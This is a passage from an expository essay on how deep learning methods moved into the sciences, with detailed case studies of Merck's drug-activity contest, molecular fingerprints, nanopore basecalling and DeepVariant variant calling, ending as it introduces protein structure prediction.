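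The Berkeley researchers expected several difficulties to persist. Scientific images can have up to 1,000 channels instead of three, and some data come as irregular grids or networks of relationships. Scientists were unlikely ever to have millions of well-labelled images. They also had to explain to colleagues what a network had learned and whether it made physical sense, while a company might accept an accurate black box. Even so, the researchers called their experience "extremely encouraging" and thought it only a matter of time before several sciences adopted deep learning. Their own trials had led them to much the same expectation as the analogy, which they had rejected as an argument.

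In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the assumption behind the analogy. They describe a "central dogma" of the field, that a new learning problem requires only new training examples because the same networks and training procedures will work. People who hold this view have little reason to ask how problems differ. Narayanan and Kapoor separate perception, such as recognising an object, from judgement and from predicting what will happen to people, and argue that success at perception is poor evidence about the other two.

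They also think that Sutton's rule fails on tasks without a clear right answer. In one study of a car finance business, a team of data scientists struggled to decide what their model should predict, and more computing power would not have settled that. The essay's evidence about what researchers believe is weaker, since it comes mainly from the writers' own conversations. They later corrected the essay to say that deep learning researchers had not thought they could predict the future accurately, but were surprised to learn how low the accuracy was on social questions and how hard it was to beat simple regression.

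Narayanan and Kapoor accept that deep learning is more general than earlier methods and that its researchers have often proved sceptics wrong. But their argument implies that how much a scientist can expect from it depends on the kind of problem. Finding cells in a microscope image is a perception problem much like those in ImageNet, but predicting which patients will respond to a drug is not, even if the input is an image.

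### Why ImageNet became the example

A single contest is weak evidence that a method is generally useful, yet this one persuaded many people. To explain why, Dotan and Milli borrow the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's idea of an exemplar, a solved problem that a research community treats as a guide to solving others. Researchers commit to a type of model, such as deep networks, when an exemplar convinces them that this type will do well on many other problems if they put in the work.

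Schmidhuber's group had won the last of its four contests only ten days before the ImageNet contest of 30 September 2012, and the speech results were older still. Matthew Zeiler, one of the 2013 ImageNet winners, later recalled that the speech results "didn't take off publicly" as the ImageNet result did. Dotan and Milli think that ImageNet's size was an important part of the reason. Sceptics had asked Jia Deng why anyone would try to recognise thousands of kinds of object when programs could not recognise one kind well, and for its first two years the contest was only a "taster" alongside PASCAL VOC. A win across 1,000 categories looked like evidence about vision as a whole. Sutskever remembered thinking that a really good result on ImageNet would mean "you could solve image recognition".

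AlexNet's margin of victory is a simpler explanation. Size and margin probably both mattered, and nothing in the record separates their effects. The contest also took time to become famous. Markoff didn't mention it in his report eight weeks later, and he identified Hinton's students only as the winners of the drug contest.

By 2018, ImageNet's special status was visible in scientific citations. For *Deep Learning in Science*, Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020) collected papers on neural networks from across the sciences and listed the 18 works that had ranked among the five most cited in at least one year since 2000. The AlexNet paper came first with 7,177 citations, and the general argument for deep learning that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published in 2015 already had 3,542. None of the 18 was about speech recognition, although deep learning had succeeded there before it did in image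 recognition. Some of the AlexNet citations must come from people who used it as a tool, but scientists evidently knew deep learning mainly through images.

Shared expectations also influence where money and researchers go, which can help make the expectations come true. Dotan and Milli describe a self-reinforcing process in which, as more researchers committed to deep networks, Google and Facebook built free software for the networks and Nvidia designed chips for them, making them easier to use than competing methods. The computing power behind leading results doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) also describes how Google recruited Hinton and in 2014 bought DeepMind, a London AI company, and how Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to start a laboratory.

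Later comparisons between deep networks and other methods are hard to interpret. If deep networks won in 2018, some of their lead may have come from six years of better software, cheaper chips and more skilled people. Those advantages cannot explain all of it, because the speech networks of 2009 to 2012 and AlexNet won before most of that investment.

### Counting the papers

Bianchini and colleagues give the most detailed early count of how far the methods spread. They used a program to find terms that appear in the same contexts as "deep learning" across 197,439 abstracts. They then searched Web of Science, a large index of scientific journals and conferences, for 30 of those terms and found 260,459 documents from 1990 to 2018.

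Most of the papers in that total mention neural networks but not deep learning, and many of those networks may have had a single hidden layer. A search for "deep learning" alone found 15,085 documents, and adding "neural network" raised the number to 219,782. The trends were similar when the researchers kept only search terms that begin with "deep".

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, has newer figures, but it counts every kind of AI.

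| Field | Neural network papers, share of all papers in 2018 | Growth of that share from 2017 | AI papers, share of all papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, including computer science | 2.6% | 18% | not counted |
| Physical sciences | 1.0% | 42% | 5.8% |
| Life sciences | 0.3% | 47% | 6.5% |
| Earth science | not separate | not separate | 8.8% |

The 2018 and 2025 columns measure different things, so the gap between them is not a growth rate. In Stanford HAI's own series, AI papers rose from less than 1% of natural science papers in 2010 to 6.8% in 2025. There were about 80,150 of them in 2025, 26% more than a year earlier. Even with the broadest definition, more than nine in ten papers did not concern AI.

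Neural networks had been popular in science once before. Bianchini and colleagues found that the number of papers on them grew by about 10% a year around 2005, and that this growth slowed around 2010, then recovered and reached 20%. They compare this to other new technologies, where early hopes attract many people, most give up when practical problems appear, and a second boom follows once someone solves them. Earlier papers mostly cited theory, such as the proof that a neural network can approximate any continuous function, while later ones cited demonstrations like AlexNet.

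The same data suggest that scientists gradually began to use the methods on their own. In 1990 about 70% of neural network papers in the life sciences also counted as computer science, and by 2018 only about 20% did. In the physical sciences the share rose to about 20% in 2000 and then fell to about 10%. Bianchini and colleagues interpret this as a shift from projects shared with computer scientists to ordinary work within each field. But papers are classified by journal, so the fall could also mean that biology journals became more willing to publish neural network papers.

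### Borrowed networks and borrowed designs

These counts do not separate papers that reused trained weights from papers that adopted only the method. *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse in the Scientific Process* (Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to making that distinction. The team searched the journals of four large open-access publishers for terms such as "deep learning", "model weights" and "pre-trained model", and kept the natural-science papers that had been cited at least once. They then used a language model to read and classify the remaining 6,956 papers.

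It judged that 4,656 of the papers used deep learning and that 1,833 of those (39%) reused a pretrained model. In 1,329 cases the scientists had adapted the model to a different task, as when one team retrained an image network to classify dinosaur footprints. In 318 they had made an existing model run in a different computing environment, and in 50 they had rebuilt a model from its published description. Reuse began to grow steadily in 2016, four years after the use of deep learning did. It was most common in biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, with 888 papers. Scientists used pretrained models by far most often to process experimental data, and only 55 papers used one to help form a hypothesis.

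On these figures, about three in five of the papers that used deep learning did not report reusing a pretrained model, which suggests that transfer of method is at least as common in science as transfer of weights. The evidence is rough, and because the search terms favoured papers about pretrained models, the true share of reuse may be lower. The researchers checked the language model against only 20 hand-labelled examples, adjusting its instructions until it agreed with the labels 90% of the time. Because they selected papers by deep learning keywords, the figures do not measure what share of all scientists use the methods.

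### What happens to the papers that adopt deep learning

Bianchini and colleagues compared health science papers that use neural networks with those that don't. They rated a paper as more novel if it cited journals that are rarely cited together. Papers that use neural networks were less novel by this measure. They received more citations on average, and their citation counts varied more.

One reading is that individual researchers gain attention from using deep learning while their fields explore less. Bianchini and colleagues suggest that scientists were using it more to cope with growing knowledge within a specialism than to connect specialisms. The correlation has other possible causes. A fashionable method may attract citations whatever a paper finds, and deep learning may appeal most to scientists who already work on well-defined problems with large datasets. Citing a familiar set of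 journals is only a rough sign that an idea is unoriginal.

In all such counts, a paper adds one to the total whether its network beat a simple baseline by a wide margin, beat it narrowly because of data leakage, or was never compared with one. Scientists who drop a network because it is no better than their old method seldom publish that result, so most of them are missing from the figures. Rapid adoption is good evidence that many scientists expected the methods to help, but finding out whether they did requires re-running the studies or testing the systems in use.

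### Benchmarks and monoculture

Koch and Peterson argue that sciences adopting deep learning may also be adopting AI research's way of judging claims. Their history of AI research up to 2021 draws on interviews, archives and computational analysis. In most sciences, they write, researchers judge a claim slowly and by several standards, including accuracy, simplicity, explanatory power and cost. In AI research, DARPA's shared tests made accuracy on a dataset the main standard, and anyone could check it immediately.

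That made AI research fast and, in Koch and Peterson's view, also narrow. If a paper needs a record score to succeed, the safest plan is to improve a method that already works, and the surest way to improve deep networks was to make them larger. Larger networks need more data and computing power, which put Google, Facebook and Microsoft in a position to set the agenda. Koch and Peterson call this a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which gives high yields but less variety.

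Koch and Peterson expect the monoculture to spread along with the networks. Scientists cannot easily inspect how a network with millions of weights reaches its answer, so they have to judge it by its score on a benchmark, which favours questions with clear numerical answers. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Structural biologists already held a contest every two years with clear goals and scores, which made the problem ideal for deep learning, and AlphaFold effectively solved the prediction task. But according to Koch and Peterson, biologists are no closer to understanding how a protein folds, and must decide whether that problem is still worth working on.

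Other researchers also worry about the influence of benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. A recurring theme is that benchmarks both measure models and change what developers train and build. The review can't be used to estimate how common this view is, because the researchers found publications by starting from well-known critiques and following the citations, and they left out most papers that propose new benchmarks.

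Koch and Peterson themselves say that AI made its most dramatic progress after the field gave up much of its independence, and largely because it did so. They treat this as a serious challenge to the belief that science needs undirected research to advance. When two researchers compared deep learning to "alchemy" in a 2017 speech, because nobody could explain why its training methods worked, LeCun objected strongly. He replied that rejecting a better method for lack of a theory was like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

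Shared tests can also show clearly when methods fail. In 2017 social scientists ran a contest to predict life outcomes for children in a long-running family study, and the machine learning methods of the time could not make up for the limited data. A failure measured on common data is more informative than scattered failures that go unpublished. Koch and Peterson suggest that sociology, a field with little agreement, might gain from more such contests.

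The evidence for what happened within AI research is much stronger than the evidence for its spread to other sciences, and some newer evidence counts against that spread. Stanford HAI reports that most AI models built for science come from universities and government laboratories, although companies lead in weather and climate. Larger models have not always performed better, either. In molecular biology, a protein model with 111 million parameters outperformed the previous leading methods on a standard benchmark, and a genomics model with 200 million parameters outperformed one with 40 billion.

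## Predicting drug activity: a speech method enters chemistry

Dahl led the team that won Merck's 2012 contest in predicting drug activity. He writes on his website that he and his collaborators also trained the first successful deep networks for speech recognition. Nobody on the team was a chemist. Merck later released the data and repeated the comparison more carefully, so this transfer of method is unusually well documented.

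### Molecules as lists of substructures

Drug companies measure how strongly thousands of compounds act on a protein, or how quickly the liver breaks them down. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model learns from these measurements to predict the activity of untested compounds, so that chemists can test the most promising first. For a compound that blocks a protein, the activity is usually −log₁₀ of the concentration that halves the protein's function. A compound that needs one millionth of a mole per litre scores 6, and one ten times as potent scores 7.

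The model needs each molecule as a list of numbers. *Deep Neural Nets as a Method for Quantitative Structure−Activity Relationships* (Ma, Sheridan and colleagues, 2015) describes the lists Merck used. Most entries were atom pairs, which chemists introduced in 1985. Each records the types of two atoms and the number of bonds between them. Ethanol, a chain of two carbons and an oxygen, has three pairs: the two carbons, one bond apart; the middle carbon and the oxygen, one bond apart; and the end carbon and the oxygen, two bonds apart. A second, coarser set sorts atoms into seven classes, such as positively charged or water-repelling. The contest used about 11,000 descriptors in all, most of them zero for any one molecule. Their order is arbitrary, so convolution offers no advantage, and Dahl's team used fully connected layers like those of the first speech networks.

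Merck scored the predictions by R², the squared correlation between the predicted activities p and the measured activities y in the test set:

R² = cov(p, y)² / (var(p) × var(y)).

R² is near 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the measurements and 1 if the two form a straight line when plotted against each other. It ignores shifts and changes of scale in the predictions, so a model whose predictions were all one unit too high could still score 1. That suits a company that mainly wants to rank compounds, and Merck's researchers found models with an R² as low as 0.3 useful.

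### The split by date

For each dataset, Merck put the first 75% of the molecules it had tested into the training set and the later 25% into the test set. This is harder than a random split because chemists test similar molecules in series. If they test 300 variants of one molecule and then 100 of another, a split by date puts all 100 in the test set, whereas a random split puts about 75 of them in the training set, where a model can learn from them to predict the other 25.

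The split by date is also fairer, because a company only needs predictions for compounds it has not yet tested. Ma and colleagues report that date-split scores were closer than random-split scores to the accuracy of predictions for future compounds. But splitting by date makes networks harder to tune. Researchers usually choose a network's settings by testing them on held-out training data, and on some of Merck's datasets this did not find good settings for the later molecules.

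### What the contest measured

The contest ran on Kaggle with a prize of $40,000, according to the Kaggle case study *Merck achieves 17% predictive improvement in drug discovery with Kaggle*. The contest had 15 datasets of 2,092 to 50,000 molecules. Merck's standard method was the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the molecules. The random forest's mean R² over the 15 test sets was 0.42, and the winning entry's was 0.49.

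The winning entry averaged several kinds of model. According to *Dropout*, the notice of a talk at the NIPS conference, its main component was a deep network trained with dropout, which AlexNet also used. The entry also included gradient boosting, which grows decision trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, and Gaussian processes, which predict from the most similar training molecules.

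The size of the gain depends on how one expresses it. The case study's 17% is the relative rise in R², and Dahl, Jaitly and Salakhutdinov (2014), in *Multi-task Neural Networks for QSAR Predictions*, put the improvement at about 15%. *Using Deep Learning to Predict Molecule Activity with Its Structure* (Ma, 2018) reports that the average correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.70. If activities and predictions followed bell-shaped curves, the 10% of compounds with the highest predicted activity would average 1.14 standard deviations above the mean at a correlation of 0.65 and 1.23 at 0.70. A perfect model would reach 1.75. The gain is useful but modest, and the share of variation left unexplained fell by only about an eighth.

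The winning entry predicted the hidden test set better than the others, and the margin was convincing, since Merck's researchers had seldom seen any method in ten years beat random forests so consistently. But the entry mixed the neural network with other models, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the network. It also does not show how much came from the method rather than the skill of the people who tuned it.

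The lack of a chemist on the team is also weaker evidence than it seems. Merck had disguised the names of the descriptors to protect its compounds, so a chemist on a rival team could not have worked out the structures. Chemists had designed the descriptors, so the contest tested how well a network uses expert features and left open whether it could learn better ones.

### Merck's follow-up

Ma and colleagues, including Dahl, tested the network on its own. They first trained more than 50 networks with fairly arbitrary settings on the contest data. The networks' mean R² was 0.043 higher than the random forest's, and on average they did better on 11 of the 15 datasets. The team then settled on a design with four hidden layers of 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 1,000 units. With 11,000 descriptors, this network has about 55 million weights, nearly as many as AlexNet, but it was trained on only about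 150,000 measurements.

| Test set | Random forest, R² | Network, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for oil over water (logD) | 0.685 | 0.822 |
| Binding to blood plasma proteins | 0.420 | 0.598 |
| Orexin 2 receptor | 0.580 | 0.707 |
| Thrombin | 0.222 | 0.375 |
| Uptake of oral doses in rats | 0.098 | 0.168 |
| DPP4, a diabetes target | 0.232 | 0.194 |
| Mean of the 15 contest datasets | 0.423 | 0.496 |
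| Mean of 15 new datasets | 0.361 | 0.411 |

The last row is the strongest evidence because it comes from datasets that weren't used to choose the design. Ma and colleagues chose it by its scores on the contest's test sets, then applied it unchanged to 15 more Merck datasets, also split by date. It beat the random forest on 13 of them. The advantage was therefore not limited to the contest data, though all 30 datasets came from one company.

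Not every technique from speech recognition helped. Generative pretraining lowered the mean R² by 0.019. Depth helped less than in speech, and a network with a single hidden layer of 12 units matched the random forest. By 2018 Ma had found no benefit beyond three or four layers, and suggested that expert-designed descriptors leave little for deeper layers to learn.

The winning team had also trained one network on all 15 datasets at once, with shared hidden layers and a separate output for each. Ma and colleagues found that this helped on the smaller datasets but not on the two largest. They doubted that shared molecules were the explanation, because 85% of the molecules appeared in only one dataset. Three years later, Ma found that shared molecules probably were the explanation for one pair of datasets. Of the 3,704 test molecules for the orexin 2 receptor, 2,327 were in the training set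 for the related orexin 1 receptor, and the two activities had a correlation of 0.65. The joint network had therefore been trained on closely related measurements for most of the orexin 2 test molecules, while the random forest for orexin 2 had not. A company may have such measurements when it needs a prediction, so using them is not necessarily data leakage, but it exaggerates the advantage of the network itself. The 15 new datasets avoid the problem because Ma and colleagues trained a separate network on each.

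Ma's slides call deep learning an "evolutionary" improvement for this task and not yet a revolutionary one.

### A larger test in Linz

A group in Linz, Austria, objected that the contest was too small to predict results on a drug company's full records. In *Deep Learning as an Opportunity in Virtual Screening* (2014), Unterthiner, Mayr and colleagues built a test from the public database ChEMBL, with about 743,000 compounds and 2.1 million measurements. They did not split the data by date, but they kept each group of similar compounds entirely in either the training or the test data, which also prevents a model from relying on close matches between the two.

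The team scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen active compound above a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5. Over 1,230 protein targets, the network averaged 0.830, a support vector machine 0.816 and logistic regression 0.796. The team's versions of two commercial methods scored 0.755 and 0.699. The network beat these two by a wide margin, but it beat the support vector machine, a well-tuned older method, by only 0.014. The comparison included no random forest, and some of the network designs the team considered had only one hidden layer, so the results are weak evidence that depth helps.

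### Can networks learn better descriptions than chemists?

Chemists call a list of substructures like Merck's a molecular fingerprint. The usual standard of comparison is the extended-connectivity fingerprint (ECFP), published in 2010 and based on an algorithm from the 1960s. A program gives every atom a number that encodes its element and bonds. It then combines each atom's number with its neighbours' to describe the substructure within one bond of the atom, and repeats this for larger distances. It divides each resulting number by a fixed length, often 2,048, and uses the remainder as a position in the list. Substructures numbered 10,250 and 14,346 both leave a remainder of 10, so they share a position and a model cannot distinguish them.

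Neural networks can take the molecule itself as input. A graph neural network treats atoms as points and bonds as connections, and each layer updates every atom's numbers using those of its neighbours. This resembles ECFP, except that the network learns the rule for combining the numbers. Other networks take the molecule as a line of text. Researchers pretrain these models on up to millions of molecules and then reuse them on small datasets, as others reuse weights trained on ImageNet.

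In *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning*, Praski, Adamczyk and Czech (2025) compared 24 pretrained networks and four fingerprints on 25 datasets. They kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained the same simple classifiers on each model's output. Only one network, CheMeleon, did better than the ECFP fingerprint. Seven were practically equivalent to ECFP and 16 were worse.

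Even CheMeleon's advantage is slight. Its average AUC was 81.2%, against 80.0% for ECFP. On 11 further datasets it was 82.1% against 81.0%, a difference so small that the statistical test was inconclusive. ECFP processed 10,000 molecules in under a second on ordinary processors, while CheMeleon needed about ten seconds on a graphics processor.

The four networks that ranked above ECFP on average were all pretrained to predict properties that chemists could already compute from a molecule's structure. Most of the others were pretrained on more generic tasks that resemble the training of language models, such as filling in hidden parts of a molecule.

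These results are compatible with Merck's. Merck gave the same expert descriptors to a network and a random forest and found that the network made better predictions. Praski and colleagues gave different descriptions to the same simple classifiers and found that the learned descriptions were rarely better. They also excluded fine-tuning, which might have helped the networks on larger datasets.

In *When Does Conformer Geometry Help?* (Cheng, Jin and Zhang, 2026), whether neural networks beat fingerprints depended on the set-up. Cheng, Jin and Zhang computed 50 possible three-dimensional shapes for each molecule, which fingerprints ignore, and gave summaries of them to several kinds of network. A fingerprint with boosted trees beat all of these networks on every dataset, and the best network's typical error was 8.5% to 79% larger. But networks that learned directly from the atoms' coordinates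 had errors 21 to 42% smaller than the fingerprint's on properties such as solubility in water. On solubility, 28 hand-designed shape measurements did about as well as one of those networks. The solubility datasets have only about 640 to 1,100 molecules, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

The other study's results favour networks, though it trained them on fingerprints. In *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints*, Money-Kyrle, Dablander and colleagues (2026) taught a graph network to predict the ECFP of about 462,000 molecules. They then used its output to predict six properties that the company Biogen had measured for 3,521 drug-like molecules. They split the data into groups of similar molecules 1,000 times, and the pretrained network beat the fingerprints on five of the six properties.

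A control experiment makes that result harder to interpret. Money-Kyrle and colleagues also tested the same network with random weights, and the pretrained version beat it on only three of the six datasets. On two others, the gain seems to have come from the list of substructures the network took as input rather than from what it had learned. The results also depended on the model trained on the network's output. With boosted trees, the pretrained network did worse than the best fingerprint on several other datasets, but with kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts from similarity to the training molecules, it did as well or better on all of those.

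### Blind contests since 2025

Newer contests use the design that Merck used in 2012, with measurements the entrants have not seen, and multi-task networks have done well in them. In a 2025 contest on antiviral compounds, a team using graph networks trained only on public data came second of 39, as reported in *ChemProp multi-task models for predicting ADME properties in the Polaris challenge* (2025). (ADME stands for absorption, distribution, metabolism and excretion.)

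OpenADMET's *Blind Challenges* announced a larger contest for October 2025, with data from the company Expansion Therapeutics. The organisers again split the data by date, according to *Probabilistic Contrastive Pretraining for Multi-task ADME Property Prediction* (2026). More than 370 teams entered, and Merck, whose standard method in 2012 had been the random forest, finished near the top with a graph network. The network learned 40 properties at once from the contest's data and about 700,000 of Merck's own compounds, according to *Applying Real-World Drug Discovery Experience in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026), Collaborative Drug Discovery's summary of the team's talk. Few other entrants could have had such data, so the ranking gives little indication of how much of the success was due to the network.

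Merck's extra data improved predictions for only some properties, including solubility. For logD, a network trained on the contest's much smaller dataset did better. Merck's internal models reached an R² of about 0.9 on the company's own later compounds but only about 0.75 on the contest's. The team thinks a likely reason is that the two laboratories measured logD differently.

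## Borrowed methods that worked in biology

Merck gave its networks lists of numbers that chemists had designed. Some biologists, whose data looked much more like sound or pictures, borrowed whole network designs from speech and image recognition. Three of the resulting networks changed how biologists work. One reads DNA from an electric current, one finds the variants in a person's genome, and one predicts the shapes of proteins.

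### Reading DNA from an electric current

In 2014 the British company Oxford Nanopore released the first commercial sequencer that reads DNA with a nanopore, a tiny hole in a membrane. A voltage drives a current through the hole while a motor protein feeds a single strand of DNA through it. The bases inside the hole alter the current, and a program called a base caller translates the recorded current into the letters A, C, G and T. Davis compares base calling to voice recognition in *Transforming Basecalling in Genomic Sequencing*, an article for the company.

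Nanopore sequencing and speech recognition both turn a long, noisy signal into a much shorter string of symbols, without knowing in advance where one symbol ends and the next begins. In the pores that Oxford Nanopore sold from 2016, DNA moves at about 450 bases a second and the machine samples the current 4,000 times a second. Each base gets about nine measurements on average, but the strand speeds up and slows down, as a speaker does. About five bases sit in the narrowest part of the pore at once, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations, so neighbouring bases affect one another's signal, as neighbouring sounds do in speech. Long runs of one repeated base are especially hard to read because the current barely changes, and the only clue to the number of bases is how long it stays flat.

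The first base callers had much the same structure as the speech recogniser of 2008. A program cut the trace into "events", stretches of roughly constant current, and a hidden Markov model matched the events to DNA. The model had 4,096 states, one for every sequence of six bases. From AACTGT it would normally move to ACTGTA, ACTGTC, ACTGTG or ACTGTT.

In *DeepNano*, Boža, Brejová and Vinař (2017) kept the events but replaced the hidden Markov model with a recurrent network, citing the success of such networks in speech recognition. Accuracy is the share of positions that match after a program has lined up the read with the true sequence. On the same *E. coli* reads, the company's hidden Markov model was 71.3% accurate, another hidden Markov model 68.3%, and DeepNano 77.9%. DeepNano made 23% fewer errors than the company's program, a gain similar to those of the first deep speech networks.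 Its lead was smaller when the machine had read both strands of each molecule, at 88.5% against 86.8%.

*Chiron* (Teng, Cao and colleagues, 2018) also removed the events. Its structure is similar to that of Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from 2016. Five convolutional layers with residual shortcuts pick out local patterns in the raw current, three recurrent layers combine them over a longer stretch, and connectionist temporal classification (CTC) sums over all the possible timings. In the team's tests, five convolutional layers alone had an error of 0.39 per base, three recurrent layers alone had 0.30, and a network with three of each had 0.20.

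Chiron needed only 4,000 training reads, half from *E. coli* and half from a virus called lambda. An older base caller supplied a first set of labels, which the team corrected against the known genomes. The error rates in the table count wrong, missing and extra bases, as word error rate does for words. Oxford Nanopore's cloud service, Metrichor, still cut the trace into events, but the company's Albacore 2 program worked directly from the raw current, like Chiron.

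| Test reads | Metrichor | Albacore 2 | Chiron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda virus | 15.9% | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| *E. coli* | 13.3% | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Tuberculosis bacterium | 14.4% | 12.7% | 13.4% |
| Human | 24.8% | 20.8% | 22.8% |

Chiron beat Albacore 2 only on the two organisms it had been trained on. It did better than Metrichor on the other two, which is the more impressive result because the network had not been trained on human DNA. But it was too slow for routine work. Wick, Judd and Holt (2019) calculated in *Performance of neural network basecalling tools for Oxford Nanopore sequencing* that it would need more than a month to process the output of one typical run.

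The first two models in Oxford Nanopore's *Bonito*, an open-source base caller, were versions of QuartzNet, a convolutional speech recogniser with CTC output. The company later switched to a recurrent network and used a conditional random field (CRF) to produce the output. Speech engineers often pair CTC with a language model, but a newly sequenced organism has no equivalent dictionary. Successive groups of five bases in the pore must overlap, however, so if the pore holds ACGTA now, the next group must begin with CGTA. The CRF scores each move from one group to the next, so neighbouring outputs constrain one another.

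Wright (2020), in *Bonito basecalling with R9.4.1*, reported that this version cut the most common error rate among human reads by a third compared with the company's standard program. An outside team, Pagès-Gallego and de Ridder (2023), built 90 networks from the parts of existing base callers and trained them on the same data for *Comprehensive benchmark and architectural analysis of deep learning models*. Changing the output stage from CTC to a CRF raised the share of matching bases by 4 percentage points on average.

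They also found that recurrent layers beat transformer layers on every measure. Oxford Nanopore nevertheless moved its largest model to a transformer, and Davis reports better accuracy for the same amount of computing. The company kept recurrent networks in its smaller models, where they were still competitive, so the two findings may apply to different sizes of network. The transformer is also adapted to the pore. It uses only a small window of neighbouring positions, because bases further along the strand carry almost no information about the current.

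Better networks are only part of the reason basecalling accuracy has risen. In *From squiggle to basepair*, Rang, Kloosterman and de Ridder (2018) report accuracy below 60% for the first devices and about 85% by 2018, and they credit new pores as well as new software. In 2026 the largest model read five bacterial genomes with a median accuracy of 99.13%. Only comparisons on identical reads, like DeepNano's, separate the effect of the software from that of the pores.

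Training data remain a weak point. Many bacteria attach methyl groups to particular short sequences, which changes the electrical current, and a network trained without examples of those groups misreads the sequences. In 2019 Wick and colleagues combined many overlapping reads of one *Klebsiella* genome, which removes most random errors. About 70% of the errors left by the company's programs at the time were at methylated sites. When they trained the company's network on DNA from 50 bacteria, mostly *Klebsiella* and its relatives, the remaining error fell from about 0.5% to 0.14%, but the retrained network did worse than the standard one on more distant species.

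A similar problem appeared in 2026, when Oxford Nanopore's new mid-sized model left about 100 errors in each *Klebsiella* genome, compared with a median of 11 across all five species. *Dorado v2.0.0 part 2* (2026) reports a possible explanation from the company's head of machine learning, that the DNA contained sulphur in place of some oxygen atoms and the latest training run had no examples of this.

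### Finding variants by looking at pictures of reads

Most sequencers read a genome in short pieces, called reads, and cover each position many times. Where reads differ from the reference genome, a variant caller has to distinguish real variants from sequencing errors. If 14 of 30 reads have a G where the reference has an A, the person probably inherited the G from one parent. If only one read has it, an error is more likely.

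The standard tool for finding genetic variants, the Genome Analysis Toolkit (GATK), uses a chain of models built by experts. According to *Creating a universal SNP and small indel variant caller* (Poplin et al., 2018), it uses logistic regression to model errors in single bases, a hidden Markov model to measure how well each read fits, and a naive Bayes classifier to identify variants, then filters out likely false positives. Google's DeepVariant replaced these models with one image classifier.

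DeepVariant draws a picture of the evidence at each position where a person may have a variant. Each row is a read and each column is a position in the genome. The picture stores facts such as which base the read contains and the sequencing machine's reliability score for that base, in place of the red, green and blue values in a photograph. *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* gives the picture's size as 221 by 100. The network then predicts whether the person has the variant on neither, one or both copies of the chromosome.

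The training answers came from Genome in a Bottle, a project that establishes the sequence of a few human genomes as reliably as current methods allow. Google Research's *DeepVariant* says that repeated sequencing of these genomes supplied tens of millions of examples and that the model had no specialised knowledge of genomics. That is true of the network, but the system as a whole relied on some such knowledge, because other software had already lined up the reads with the reference and people had decided what the picture should contain.

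Image recognition mainly contributed the architecture. *A multi-task convolutional deep neural network for variant calling* identifies Google's released model as an Inception v3, a later relative of GoogLeNet. A network with tens of millions of training examples has little need for weights learned from photographs. Trained weights were useful within genomics, where a laboratory with a different sequencer could start from Google's model. In the same paper, a model fine-tuned from those weights on one human chromosome reached its best score after about 65 minutes of training.

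DeepVariant won the award for single-letter variants in a 2016 contest run by precisionFDA, a platform of the US Food and Drug Administration. One of the two test genomes had no published answers, so nobody could tune a program to it, although the organisers scored only the easier regions. The usual score is

F1 = 2T / (2T + E),

where T is the number of true variants that the program found and E is the number of errors, counting both misses and false alarms. For every 1,000 variants found, the program therefore made 2,000 × (1 − F1) / F1 errors. *Comparison of three variant callers for human whole genome sequencing* later tested DeepVariant independently, following its public instructions.

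| Type of variant | F1 in the contest | Errors per 1,000 found | F1 in the independent test | Errors per 1,000 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-letter changes | 0.999 | 2 | 0.981 | 39 |
| Insertions and deletions | 0.99 | 20 | 0.94 | 128 |

DeepVariant still beat GATK in the independent test, but its error rate was higher than in the contest. Image networks also made more errors on the rebuilt ImageNet test. The independent team suggests that the filtering of the raw data and the choice of settings matter a great deal, and both differ between a contest entry and a program run with its standard instructions.

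The advantage of learning from examples was clearest when sequencing machines changed. Long reads from the company Pacific Biosciences had many false insertions and deletions, and *Google DeepVariant Boosts Accuracy of Indel Calls in PacBio Long Reads* (Versel, 2020) reports that an improved DeepVariant cut these errors by 75%. Google Research's *Improving the Accuracy of Genomic Analysis with DeepVariant 1.0* says the program had the best overall accuracy in three of the four instrument categories of the 2020 contest. But Bio-IT World's *Truth Challenge v2* (2020) reports that Sentieon, a company with its own variant caller, won the most individual awards, including some for hard-to-read regions. The competition was close by then, and the winner depended on whether one counted overall accuracy or individual awards.

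Unlike the rows of a photograph, sequencing reads can be shuffled without changing the evidence. *HELLO* (Ramachandran, Lumetta and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses networks designed around the sequencing data instead of treating the reads as an image. Google's DeepTrio, a version of DeepVariant, examines a child's reads together with those of one or both parents.

### From contact maps to AlphaFold

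A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a particular shape. Since 1994 researchers have tested methods for predicting the shape from the sequence in CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers use proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 contest, call it doubly blind in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), because the entrants don't know the structures and the assessors don't know whose predictions they are judging.

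One approach simulates the physical forces in the protein chain. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes this as theoretically appealing but very hard even for medium-sized proteins, partly because of the computing it needs. The other approach uses evidence from evolution. If two residues touch, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a compensating mutation in the other, so a program can compare thousands of related proteins and look for pairs of positions that change together.

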